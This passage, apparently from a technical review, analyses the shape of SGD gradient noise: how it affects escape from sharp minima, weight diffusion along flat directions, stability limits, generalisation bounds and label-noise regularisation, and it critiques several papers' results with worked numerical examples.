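In steep directions the cancellation hardly matters, because the gradient removes each kick long before the epoch ends. Kühn and Rosenow assume that the noise is proportional to the curvature and does not depend on the weights. They therefore predict that the variance is proportional to the curvature up to a crossover value, and the same in every direction above it. They tested the theory on LeNet, using the top 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors, and found that the fluctuations of the loss were 62 per cent smaller than a constant variance would imply. They also report that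 analysing the principal components of a path of limited length, as Feng and Tu did, produces significant artefacts. In their own theory, steeper directions move more only below the crossover, where the variance grows as F⁻² rather than F⁻⁴.

In the earlier example, with 1,000 batches per epoch and no momentum, the cancellation reduces the variance in each shallow direction to about 1/300 of its value for independent batches. Together, the 10,000 shallow directions still account for about three-quarters of the total spread. Shuffling therefore restricts the weights far more than independent draws do, without changing the rank of Σ, but it does not confine them to the ten steep directions.

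### Where the diffusion model fails

Most of these calculations treat SGD as a continuous diffusion. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) expand the exact update in powers of the learning rate η and find that the usual diffusion model omits a term proportional to the square of the full gradient. This term has the same order in η as the noise that the model keeps.

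Their one-dimensional example has a loss whose curvature varies between batches, with mean λ and variance q. The variance of the weight settles at a finite value under the two models if

- SGD: ηq < λ(2 − ηλ);
- diffusion model: ηq < 2λ.

With λ = 10 and η = 0.1, the limit on q is 100 for SGD and 200 for the diffusion model. For q between 100 and 200, the diffusion model predicts that the weight stays near the minimum, while the variance under SGD grows exponentially. Even with q = 0, the variance under SGD is twice what the diffusion model predicts. The two agree when ηλ is small, so the error is largest in the steepest directions.

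Ignashin and colleagues find that near a minimum, if the noise is roughly proportional to curvature, the variance of the weights along steep directions levels off at a value that does not depend on the curvature. Along nearly flat directions, the variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. They tested this with 50 runs from the same starting point in a small language model with 6.6 million weights. Along the 20 steepest directions, the variance levelled off at a value that hardly depended on the curvature and was proportional to the learning rate. The diffusion model underestimated this value more and more as the learning rate rose. They tested the growth along flat directions only in a smaller model, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. In that model, the variance levelled off along steep directions and kept growing along flat ones, as predicted.

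Their theory and the larger experiment use batches drawn with replacement, so the steady growth in flat directions does not contradict Kühn and Rosenow. How far the weights drift along a flat valley can depend on how the program draws its batches, even if Σ is the same.

### What restricted diffusion would require

Li and Huang's conclusion requires the noise to stay in one fixed subspace that the deterministic motion never mixes with the rest of the space, as in Barbieri and colleagues' theorem for a quadratic loss. That theorem does not limit the number of dimensions in the subspace. Even a correct limit of C dimensions at each step would not be enough, because the noise could use a different C dimensions at the next step.

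SGD meets these requirements for some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are always black, but these directions are unrelated to the number of outputs. In the rest of weight space, the residuals and Jacobians change during training, and the noisy directions change with them. The bulk also has its own noise, which accumulates along flat directions. These studies have not measured how much of the resulting spread lies in the bulk of a large network. The 50-run experiment followed 20 directions out of 6.6 million, and the LeNet experiment followed 5,000 directions.

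## Does anisotropic noise help training leave sharp minima?

Anisotropic noise can move the weights out of a sharp minimum much faster than isotropic noise of the same total variance, provided that the noise is large in a direction that leads out. Small experiments show this faster exit, but they don't establish whether SGD climbs over a barrier in the loss or leaves because its steps are too large to stay in such a sharp minimum.

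### How fast the noise raises the loss

Suppose the weights are exactly at a minimum, where the full gradient is zero. One step of SGD then moves them by a random displacement δ with covariance η²Σ/B, which raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The average rise is (η²/2B) tr(HΣ), where tr(HΣ) is the sum, over the eigenvectors of H, of the curvature times the noise variance along each one. A step takes time η in the diffusion model, so after a short time t the loss has risen on average by

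(t/2)(η/B) tr(HΣ).

Zhu and colleagues call this average rise the escaping efficiency and use tr(HΣ) to compare noise of different shapes. For a given total variance, tr(HΣ) is largest when all the noise lies along the top eigenvector of H, so the most efficient noise by this measure has rank one. If the curvature is equal in every direction, the shape of the noise doesn't affect tr(HΣ).

Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.1 in 999 others, and the total noise variance is 1:

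| Shape of the noise | Variance in the sharp direction | Variance in each shallow direction | tr(HΣ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Proportional to H | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 50 |
| All in the sharp direction | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The loss initially rises 500 times as fast with fully aligned noise as with isotropic noise, and 250 times as fast with noise proportional to the curvature.

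This advantage in the average loss is temporary. For a quadratic loss and constant noise, Zhu and colleagues derive that the average loss has risen by (η/4B) tr[(I − e^(−2Ht))Σ] at time t. As t grows, this rise approaches (η/4B) tr Σ, which does not depend on the shape of the noise. With a learning rate of 0.001, fully aligned noise has raised the loss almost 200 times as much as isotropic noise after 20 steps, but after 20,000 steps the two averages are within 2 per cent of each other.

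The size of the fluctuations around the average still differs. Isotropic noise spreads the rise in loss over 1,000 directions, whose fluctuations largely cancel, so the loss stays within a few per cent of its average. When all the noise is in one direction, the loss exceeds four times its average about 5 per cent of the time, which practically never happens with isotropic noise.

### A bound on the advantage

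Zhu and colleagues also state a general result with two conditions. All but m of the P eigenvalues of H must be smaller than λ₁P^(−d), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and d > ½. The noise variance along the top eigenvector must be at least aλ₁ tr Σ/tr H for some positive a, which equals 1 if the noise is proportional to H. Under these conditions, the ratio of tr(HΣ) to its value under isotropic noise is supposed to grow as aP^(2d−1).

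That cannot be right for every d above ½. The ratio never exceeds P, because λ₁ is at most tr H, whereas P^(2d−1) is greater than P once d is above 1. The printed proof drops a factor of λ₁. Restoring it gives a lower bound of

aP/(m + (P − m)P^(−d))²,

which grows as aP^(2d−1) for d between ½ and 1 and levels off near aP/m² for larger d. In the example above, m is 1 and d is about 1, and the corrected bound gives the true ratio of 250.

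The bound is much weaker for the network that Zhu and colleagues tested, which has 11,330 weights. The 140th Hessian eigenvalue was still about 1 per cent of the first. Taking m = 140 and setting all the remaining eigenvalues to 1 per cent of the first gives a bound of about 0.18a. Their estimates of a stayed below about 5, so the bound guarantees no advantage. The bound is pessimistic because it treats all 140 eigenvalues as if they were as large as the first. When Zhu and colleagues computed tr(HΣ) directly along the path of SGD, it was larger than its isotropic counterpart. In networks with one hidden layer, the ratio between the two grew as the width increased from 32 to 512 neurons.

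### Which noise left the minimum

Zhu and colleagues' main experiment used 1,200 images from Fashion-MNIST, 200 of them with random labels. They first trained the network with full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until it classified every training image correctly. They then continued from there with several kinds of noise at the same learning rate. They measured sharpness by adding a small random perturbation to every weight and recording the average rise in the loss.

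Four versions left the sharp minimum within the first 50 steps and found flatter ones:

- ordinary SGD with batches of 20;
- Gaussian noise in the 20 leading directions of Σ;
- Gaussian noise in the 20 leading directions of H;
- Gaussian noise along the top eigenvector of H alone.

Full-batch gradient descent did not leave the sharp minimum, and neither did gradient descent with isotropic noise, whether the noise matched SGD's total strength or was tuned separately. Noise with the same variance for each weight as SGD but no correlations between weights also failed to escape, so the correlations matter. Noise along a single well-chosen direction was enough to escape. Over the rest of the SGD run, tr(HΣ) fell by a factor of about 10 million, which left almost no noise for another escape.

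SGD also reached flatter regions than isotropic noise did when training VGG-11 (about 9.8 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Finding the leading directions of such a large network took too much computing power, so these runs did not test whether low-rank noise would have been enough.

Zhu and colleagues also built a loss with two weights, a sharp minimum at (1, 1) and a flat one at (−1, −1). Noise along the top eigenvector reached the flat minimum most often, in roughly a third of 100 runs, and isotropic noise reached it much less often. But the steepest direction at the sharp minimum points toward the flat one, so the design favours aligned noise.

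### Barriers in noisy and quiet directions

Zhu and colleagues use Markov's inequality to relate the average rise in loss to the chance of escape. The probability that the loss has risen by at least a given amount is at most the average rise divided by that amount. A small tr(HΣ) therefore makes a quick escape unlikely, but a large one does not guarantee it. To reach a neighbouring minimum, the weights usually have to pass near a saddle point, the lowest point on the ridge between the two minima, and the noise has to push them up to it against the gradient.

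The physicist Hendrik Kramers solved this problem for isotropic noise in 1940. In the version that Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, give, the mean escape time is

τ = (2π/|h_b|) (|det H_b|/det H_a)^(1/2) exp(ΔL/T).

H_a and H_b are the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, h_b is the negative curvature at the saddle along the escape direction, and ΔL is the height of the barrier. The temperature T is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time in each direction. The formula assumes that the barrier is much higher than T, the weights settle into the valley before they leave it, the loss is nearly quadratic around both points, and one escape route dominates.

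The time needed to escape a minimum grows exponentially with the barrier's height, while the curvature only changes the factor multiplying the exponential. If the barrier is ten times the temperature, raising it by 50% makes escape take about 150 times as long. Quadrupling the minimum's curvature in one direction only halves the escape time.

If the exit lies along a single direction that does not interact with the others, the temperature in that direction determines how long escape takes. In the example with 1,000 directions, noise proportional to H has half the isotropic variance in each shallow direction. A barrier that is ten times the isotropic temperature is therefore twenty times the temperature of this noise in a shallow direction. Escape takes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as long as with isotropic noise, even though noise proportional to H raises the loss 250 times as fast. Fully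 aligned noise would never cross the barrier in the shallow direction. In the sharp direction, noise proportional to H has 500 times the isotropic variance, so the same barrier would hardly slow escape.

### When the noise grows with the curvature or the loss

Xie and colleagues extend the calculation to SGD by setting Σ equal to H. The temperature along the exit then depends on the curvature there, and the mean escape time becomes

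τ = (2π/|h_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)],

where h_a is the curvature along the exit at the minimum and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Suppose 2BΔL/η is 20, s is ½ and |h_b| is 1. Doubling h_a from 1 to 2 lowers the exponent from 20 to 15, so SGD leaves about 150 times as fast. In one dimension, Kramers' formula would give a factor of only 1.4. This is what Xie and colleagues mean when they conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially. Since escape along directions with low curvature takes so long in this formula, they also conclude that the choice between minima happens mainly in the few directions with large eigenvalues.

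They tested the formula on a standard ten-dimensional test function and on small networks, most with ten neurons per layer, running each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape time changed with batch size, learning rate and sharpness as predicted. They varied the sharpness by replacing L(θ) with L(√c θ), which multiplies every curvature by c. But SGD on this rescaled loss follows the same path, up to scale, as SGD on the original loss with a learning rate c times as high. The sharpness test therefore repeats the learning-rate test and does not compare two minima in the same landscape. The same change of variables makes the escape rate under fixed isotropic noise exactly proportional to c, which explains why they measured a much weaker preference for flat minima with isotropic noise.

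Like other theories that make Σ a fixed multiple of H, this one wrongly allows escape at zero loss under squared loss. Mori and colleagues avoid this error with their approximation Σ ≈ 2L H. They measure time with a clock that runs at a speed proportional to the loss, which turns the problem into one with constant noise on the landscape log L. For squared loss, the escape rate is then approximately

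κ = ((h_a|h_b|)^(1/2)/2π) (L_b/L_a)^(−(B/(ηh_a) + 1 − n/2)),

where L_a and L_b are the losses at the minimum and the saddle, and n is the number of outlier eigenvalues at the minimum. Besides Kramers' usual assumptions, the derivation requires all the other eigenvalues to be practically zero and the weights to stay in the subspace of the n outliers, whose directions must not change within the valley.

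The ratio of the two losses now matters instead of their difference. With a batch size of 10, a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 10 and ten outliers, the exponent is −6. Suppose one valley has a loss of 0.01 at the bottom and 0.10 at the saddle, and another has 0.10 and 0.19. The barriers are equally high, but SGD stays in the first valley about 21,000 times as long. If the barrier is low compared with the loss at the minimum, the logarithm of the ratio is close to ΔL/L_a, and the power law reduces to an exponential like that of Xie and colleagues. Huang and Deng describe the result as a power law in the learning rate, but η is in the exponent, so small learning rates still make escape exponentially slow.

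The formula also implies that SGD cannot stay at a minimum with more than 2(B/(ηh_a) + 1) outliers, from which Mori and colleagues infer a preference for minima with few outliers. This limit matters less than it seems because even gradient descent without noise needs ηh_a to be below 2, which puts the limit above B + 2. With a batch size of 100, only a minimum with more than 102 outliers could exceed it. The theorem also holds only as η/B approaches zero, where the limit becomes infinite.

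Mori and colleagues could not tell when a network crosses a barrier, so they recorded how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold. This time grew as a power of the threshold, as predicted, both in linear regression, which has no barriers, and in a ten-neuron network that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. For the network, they estimated from the spectrum that n was about 10, then chose n = 9 to match the measured slope. These results support the account of how the loss fluctuates within a valley, but they don't test how training moves from one valley to another.

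### Heavy tails and jumps

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Gaussian noise cannot explain a preference for wide minima. Under Gaussian noise the weights follow a continuous path and have to climb the whole barrier, so the height of a valley should matter far more than its width. They model the noise with α-stable distributions, which have power-law tails and infinite variance when α is below 2. The weights can then leave a valley in one jump. The chance of a jump longer than w is proportional to w^(−α), so the time to leave a valley of width w grows as w^α and does not depend on its height. With α = 1.5, a valley twice as wide holds the weights 2.8 times as long. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds results on the first exit times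 for these processes.

The objection is sound for isotropic Gaussian noise but weaker for noise proportional to the curvature. If a valley with curvature h_a is quadratic up to a barrier at distance w, the barrier's height ΔL is ½h_a w², so the ratio ΔL/h_a in the exponent of Xie and colleagues is w²/2. That part of the exponent therefore depends only on the width, even though the noise has no jumps.

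Şimşekli and colleagues found heavy-tailed gradient noise in fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets, and larger batches hardly reduced the tails. However, they pooled the noise across weights, and pooling alone can produce heavy tails. Xie and colleagues also raise this objection, and found that noise measured across batches was nearly Gaussian when each batch had more than 16 examples. In addition, a finite training set has finitely many gradients at fixed weights, so the noise has finite variance, and an α-stable distribution with infinite variance can only approximate it.

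Huang and Deng still call the question actively debated. Heavy tails might come from noise that grows as the weights move away from the minimum, as in the theory of Mori and colleagues. In one dimension, the long-run density of a weight in their theory is proportional to L^(−(1 + B/(ηh_a))), which has power-law tails even though the noise at every point is Gaussian. If ηh_a is 1, the density falls as the inverse fourth power of the distance for a batch size of 1, and as the inverse 22nd power for a batch size of 10. The heavy tail therefore practically disappears with larger batches.

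The jump model of Şimşekli and colleagues gives every weight independent noise with the same α and scale. It can explain a preference for wide valleys, but it does not address whether low-rank noise helps.

### Two valleys that freeze

The escape formulas describe a fixed landscape, but the valleys change shape as the network learns. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined when the choice of valley becomes final. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD and, from many points along that run, started separate runs of full-batch gradient descent, which settles into the nearest valley. They treated two endpoints as the same solution if the networks misclassified nearly the same test images.

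Branches started early in training ended at different solutions, and later branches ended at flatter ones. Branches started after a certain point, the freezing time, all ended at similar solutions. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times for each of many combinations of learning rate and batch size. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) led to flatter solutions and delayed freezing, with time measured as steps times learning rate.

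Their model has two weights, x and y. Training moves slowly along y, and along x there are two equally deep valleys, one r times as flat as the other. The noise covariance is proportional to H, so the sharper valley has a higher temperature. The weights then behave as if the temperature were the same everywhere but the landscape were different. In this landscape, called the effective potential, the flat valley is √r times its actual depth and the sharp one is shallower by the same factor. With r = 4, the flat valley is effectively twice as deep and the sharp one half as deep.

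At any fixed y, stronger noise weakens this preference. Suppose r is 1.5 and the barrier's height is four times the temperature when measured from the sharp valley and six times when measured from the flat one. According to their approximate formula, the weights are then in the flat valley 90 per cent of the time, and doubling the noise lowers this to 77 per cent. Yet both the simulations and the networks ended in flatter valleys when the noise was stronger.

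The contradiction disappears because the weights eventually freeze in whichever valley they occupy. As y increases, both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise, and the barrier between them rises, so hopping becomes rare and then stops. Stronger noise keeps the weights hopping until later, when the odds favor the flat valley more. In the model, doubling the noise multiplies the odds of ending in the flat valley by about 2^((r−1)/2), which is 1.2 for r = 1.5 and 2.8 for r = 4.

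The network experiments are stronger evidence that early training matters than that SGD hops over barriers. Yang and colleagues found barriers on the straight lines between their solutions, but Huang and Deng cite many cases in which a curved path of low loss connects two minima, so SGD might move between solutions without climbing over a barrier. The experiments also had no control run with isotropic noise, so they show the effect of the noise's strength but not of its shape. The model puts the barrier in the steep, noisy direction, as does the two-weight experiment of Zhu and colleagues.

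### Instability instead of escape

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018), Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E proposed a different explanation. On this view, some minima are too sharp for SGD to stay near at a given learning rate and batch size, so it leaves without needing a rare climb out of the minimum.

Consider one weight x and a minimum at x = 0 that fits every example perfectly. Example i has the loss ½hᵢx², with a different curvature hᵢ for each example. There is no noise at the minimum itself, but away from it each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh_B, where h_B is the average curvature in the batch. If h is the mean of the hᵢ and v their variance, the mean square of x is multiplied at each step by (1 − ηh)² + η²v/B. It shrinks only if

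h + v/(Bh) < 2/η.

This is the same limit that Ignashin and colleagues derived for SGD. Without noise, it reduces to h < 2/η. Suppose one example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the rest have zero curvature, so that h is 1 and v is 99. With a learning rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 20. The left-hand side is 100 for a batch size of 1, so SGD leaves the minimum, and 10.9 for a batch size of 10, so it stays. Full-batch gradient descent would stay at any learning rate below 2.

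The shape of the noise matters here as well. *The Alignment Property of SGD Noise and How It Helps Select Flat Minima*, by Wu, Wang and Su (2022), brings the alignment of Σ with H into the stability analysis. A short calculation shows why alignment matters. Near a minimum with zero loss, the noise in one step adds (η²/2B) tr(HΣ) to the average loss. Substituting Σ ≈ 2L H turns this into (η²/B) tr(H²) times the current loss, so the loss must grow on average unless

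tr(H²) < B/η².

In the example with 1,000 directions, tr(H²) is about 10,000, so SGD with a batch size of one is stable only if the learning rate is below 0.01. Gradient descent without noise is stable up to 0.02. If the noise had the same total variance but were isotropic, its limit would be 0.16, which has no effect because gradient descent is already unstable above 0.02. Aligned noise can therefore drive SGD out of a minimum that would remain stable under isotropic noise of the same total variance.

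The two explanations make different predictions. Escaping over a barrier takes exponentially longer as B/η grows, but it can always happen while there is noise at the minimum. Escape through instability happens only above a threshold, where the distance from the minimum grows by a constant factor per step on average and the valley's height hardly affects how soon the weights leave. Below that threshold, SGD settles into a perfect fit and stays there. The exits within 50 steps in the Fashion-MNIST experiment look more like instability, since training had started from almost zero loss. Some of the escapes that Xie and colleagues timed took up to 100,000 steps, which suggests that the weights left through rare climbs over a barrier.

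Instability also limits sharpness before the weights reach a minimum. According to Huang and Deng, noise from random batches typically keeps the largest Hessian eigenvalue below 2/η, the edge of stability for full-batch descent, so SGD tends to end up at flatter solutions than gradient descent with the same learning rate. The term v/(Bh) may explain why the limit is lower for SGD and why it falls as batches get smaller.

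Yang and colleagues object that instability cannot be the whole explanation, because training in their model favors the flat valley even when both valleys are stable. This shows that instability is not necessary for the effect. But the noise in their model does not grow with distance from a valley's floor, so this kind of instability cannot occur there, and their network experiments do not separate the two mechanisms.

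Both mechanisms favour flat minima only to the extent that the noise follows the curvature. Huang and Deng note that the preference can reverse if the label noise is anisotropic. Xu and colleagues analyse this case in deep linear networks.

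## Does the shape of the noise improve generalisation?

In networks trained on the same examples many times, noise with SGD's covariance usually gives better test accuracy than isotropic noise. However, full-batch gradient descent can match SGD when explicit regularisation replaces the noise, and the benefit of the noise seems to disappear when each example appears only once. It is also unclear whether the noise's low rank contributes much to this benefit. In the cases that theorists have solved, the noise helps because its strength depends on the weights.

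### Swapping SGD's noise for designed noise

In Zhu and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment, the versions that left the sharp minimum, including the one with noise in a single direction, reached minima that generalised better. They had plenty of room to improve, because they started from a minimum where gradient descent had memorised the random labels in the training set.

They also trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 SVHN images, with batches of 100 and no data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalisation. SGD reached higher test accuracy than full-batch gradient descent, with or without added isotropic noise. This held whether the isotropic noise matched SGD's total variance or had its own tuned strength. SGD also did better than gradient descent with noise that matched its variance for each weight but had no correlations between weights. They used the learning rate that worked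 best for full-batch gradient descent, so that choice did not favour SGD.

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) found that adding isotropic noise to full-batch gradient descent worsened both training loss and validation accuracy. They tested VGG-11 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and a fully connected network on MNIST. In VGG-11, the final weights had a norm of 369 or 443 with isotropic noise, depending on its strength, compared with 87 for gradient descent without noise and 82 for SGD. Once the loss had stopped falling, switching to SGD reduced it further, but lowering the learning rate or switching to plain gradient descent did not.

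This comparison does not isolate the shape of the noise, because Xing and colleagues did not match the total variance of their noise to that of SGD. They set the variance for every weight to 5 or 10 per cent of the largest gradient variance in the network at the start of training. They also kept it constant, whereas SGD's noise shrinks as the network fits the data. The large weight norms suggest that their noise was too strong.

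Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, kept the covariance fixed and varied the distribution. They wrote the batch gradient as a sum over all training examples,

g_B = ∑ᵢ mᵢgᵢ,

where the multiplier mᵢ is 1/B for examples in the batch and 0 for the rest. Other random multipliers with the same mean and covariance give gradient noise with the same covariance, Σ/B, but a different distribution. Changing the multipliers only reweights the losses of the examples, so this method never has to compute Σ.

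They tried Gaussian multipliers, multipliers that include each example independently with probability B/N, and Gaussian multipliers that are zero for most examples. The last two reproduce SGD's covariance only approximately. They tested the network with 11,330 weights on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, VGG-11 on SVHN, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and all versions generalised about as well as SGD. Independent noise therefore works in the multipliers, but not in the weights, where Zhu and colleagues put it, because there it removes the correlations that the gradients create.

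Wu and colleagues also used such noise to repair training with large batches. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the test accuracies were:

| Batch size | SGD | SGD with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.38% | – |
| 2,000 | 72.78% | 76.83% |
| 5,000 | 59.16% | 76.46% |

The added noise recovered all the lost accuracy. However, its strength was tuned for the best result, and the described setup has a single learning-rate schedule, so a higher learning rate might also have recovered some of the accuracy. The table also has no run with isotropic noise. Every version in these experiments kept roughly the full covariance, so the results do not show whether the few directions with the largest variance would have been enough.

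### The best shape according to a generalisation bound

Wang and colleagues derived a theoretical bound on the generalisation gap, the test loss minus the training loss, for SGD with extra Gaussian noise whose covariance S they could choose. The idea behind the bound is that a network generalises well if its final weights reveal little about any particular training example. Replacing one example shifts the next step by a random amount whose covariance is proportional to Σ, and the extra noise hides this shift best if it is strong in the directions where the shift tends to be large.

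At each step, the shape of the noise enters their bound through tr(S⁻¹Σ). For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when S is proportional to the square root of Σ, which has the same eigenvectors as Σ but the square roots of its eigenvalues. They conclude that the best noise is close to SGD's own. Their formula does not support this, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose Σ has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and the extra noise has a total variance of 11:

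| Extra noise | Variances | tr(S⁻¹Σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 5.5 and 5.5 | 18.4 |
| Proportional to Σ | 10.9 and 0.11 | 18.4 |
| Proportional to the square root of Σ | 10 and 1 | 11 |

Under this bound, noise with SGD's covariance Σ does no better than isotropic noise, and the two do equally well whenever Σ has full rank. The bound is best for noise whose covariance lies between the two.

The compromise also worked in practice on Fashion-MNIST, where noise shaped like the square root of Σ gave a smaller generalisation gap than isotropic noise of the same total variance, with almost the same training loss. This noise was still very anisotropic, since the first eigenvalue of the square root was about 3,000 times the 500th, compared with about 10 million times for Σ.

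The bound does not cover SGD without extra noise. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) extends a method that does. The proof adds Gaussian noise that is not used in training, and the covariance of this noise may depend on earlier training. This adds a term to the bound for how much the final loss would change if the noise were real.

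### Gradient noise as a measure of sensitivity

Statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They draw new samples from their data, repeat the calculation and see how much the answer varies. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) argues that random batches do something similar. If the gradient varies a lot between batches, the solution probably depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set.

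Under their assumptions, the expected generalisation gap is approximately

½ tr(HV),

where V is the average outer product, with itself, of the change in the final weights when one training example is replaced. If the replacement moves the weights by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100, it contributes 0.5 to the gap. The same movement along a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.005.

Lan and colleagues bound this quantity by two terms, one of which is proportional to the sum of tr(HΣ) over training steps, with H taken at the final weights. A large tr(HΣ) therefore loosens their bound, whereas Zhu and colleagues treat it as a benefit because they use it to measure how quickly SGD leaves a minimum. The two theories are compatible, since the minima that SGD leaves fastest would then also be the ones that generalise worst.

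To explain why SGD ends up where the gradients vary little, Lan and colleagues rely on a result that Samuel Smith and colleagues published in 2021. For small learning rates and shuffled batches much smaller than the training set, SGD on average follows the gradient of a modified loss,

L + (η/4)(‖∇L‖² + tr Σ/B).

The last term penalises noisy regions of weight space. It depends on the total variance of the noise but not on its shape, so the rank of the noise does not directly affect this mechanism.

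Lan and colleagues illustrate the idea with functions of two variables. They drew training sets from 30 functions that share a minimum at (7, 7) but have other minima or maxima elsewhere. One training set happened to have a false minimum that was deeper and wider than the shared one. SGD still went to the shared minimum, where the functions agreed more. Over 10 training sets and 100 starting points, SGD's average test loss was 5.3, compared with between 11 and 14 for gradient descent with or without isotropic noise.

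In less artificial tests, they added explicit penalties on gradient variability to SGD, which lowered the test loss in a sparse regression problem with 40 examples and 100 inputs. A penalty based on the second term of their bound, which SGD does not control, also lowered the test loss of a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, but training took about 2.2 times as long. These tests show that penalising variability helps, but not that this is why ordinary SGD generalises well.

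### Where theory can prove an advantage

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, prove that one kind of noise finds the right solution and another does not. Their model has d weights and predicts

f(x) = ∑ⱼ vⱼ²xⱼ.

The true solution is sparse, with r of the d weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. There are far fewer training examples than weights, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and most of them are wrong. Without noise, gradient descent from a large starting point finds a perfect fit near that point, with many non-zero weights.

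Label noise changes this. At each step, SGD draws one example and adds +δ or −δ to its target. This adds a random change of ±ηδxⱼvⱼ to weight j, which is proportional to the weight itself. As in two-layer linear networks with label noise, an increase and a decrease of the same proportion leave the weight slightly smaller, so it gradually shrinks. Fitting the data restores the useful weights, while the useless ones keep shrinking. With a number of examples of order r², up to logarithmic factors, and a suitable learning-rate schedule, SGD recovers the true weights to any chosen accuracy with at least 90 per cent probability.

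With isotropic noise, the weights have no such tendency to shrink. HaoChen and colleagues prove that with at most d/3 examples, Langevin dynamics has no proper long-run distribution, even if all the true weights are zero. Some combinations of weights can grow without limit without changing any prediction on the training set, and the noise pushes the weights out along them.

The theorem requires very strong label noise, of order d² times the square of the initial weights. But a similar contrast appeared in experiments with VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. In large-batch training, label noise reduced the error by around 15 per cent, enough to match small-batch training, whereas isotropic noise at its best strength reduced it by around 2 per cent.

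Label noise here differs from isotropic noise in shape, and its strength also depends on the weights. HaoChen and colleagues attribute the result to this dependence. The noise in their model becomes nearly low-rank because it has almost no variance along weights that are almost zero, but this is a consequence of finding the sparse solution.

### How label noise penalises curvature

Near a perfect fit, label noise also acts as a penalty on curvature. For squared loss and independent label noise of variance σ² in each output, the noise covariance at a perfect fit is Σ = σ²H. The Lyapunov equation used earlier for the long-run spread S of the weights becomes

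HS + SH = (ησ²/B)H.

Its solution is the same variance, ησ²/2B, in every curved direction. These fluctuations raise the average loss by ½ tr(HS), which equals

(ησ²/4B) tr H.

If the curvature varies along the surface of perfect fits, the weights drift towards places where the sum of the curvatures is smaller. HaoChen and colleagues say that a 2019 result by Blanc and colleagues implies this drift in their own model, where it reduces the norm of the weights. The 2019 result covers only the neighbourhood of a minimum. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove convergence to a point where the gradient of a loss with a similar penalty is nearly zero.

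Isotropic noise produces a different penalty because it spreads the weights less in steep directions. The same calculation then gives a drift towards a smaller sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, which is equivalent to a smaller product. Suppose one perfect fit has curvatures of 100 and 1, and another has 10 and 10. Label noise favours the second, because its curvatures sum to 20 rather than 101, while isotropic noise favours neither, because both products are 100. The shape of the noise therefore determines which kind of flatness training favours. Isotropic noise also makes the weights wander along the surface of perfect fits.

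### Does flatness predict generalisation?

This penalty improves generalisation only if flatter solutions do better on new data, and the evidence for that is mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared many predictors of generalisation in 2019, and flatness measures were among the most promising. In the VGG-11 runs of Xing and colleagues, the largest Hessian eigenvalue mostly fell as validation accuracy rose, but towards the end of training it rose again while accuracy slipped.

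The main objection to explanations based on flatness is that rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron changes the curvature but not the predictions, so two networks can differ greatly in sharpness and have identical test accuracy. Lan and colleagues consider this a serious problem. It also affects the measure that Zhu and colleagues used, which adds random perturbations of the same size to every weight.

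One response is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling cannot change. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues did this for image classifiers and fine-tuned models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with test performance. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data that differed from the training data.

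Flatness can also be too weak a criterion for generalisation. In HaoChen and colleagues' model, many solutions with reasonable curvature fit the training data perfectly but generalise badly, and in Lan and colleagues' example the false minimum was wider than the right one. So a flatter minimum at the end of training is not good evidence of better generalisation unless someone also measures test accuracy.

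### Matching SGD without noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. With random changes to the images (data augmentation), the network reached 95.68 per cent validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. When they removed this randomness too, so that every step used the exact gradient, accuracy stayed above 95 per cent.

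Standard full-batch training had not worked well. It led to sharp solutions with poor training and validation results, and earlier researchers had failed to close the gap by tuning. Geiping and colleagues made three changes:

- They trained for more steps.
- They clipped the gradient, which limits its length and prevents unstable jumps.
- They added explicit regularisation, motivated by the modified loss that describes SGD.

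The regulariser divides the training set into small batches and penalises the squared length of each batch's gradient. Averaged over batches, this squared length is approximately ‖∇L‖² + tr Σ/B, which SGD also penalises on average. With this penalty, full-batch training can have SGD's bias without its random movement. This is a useful counterexample, because some theorists had doubted that any explicit penalty could reproduce the effect of the training method.

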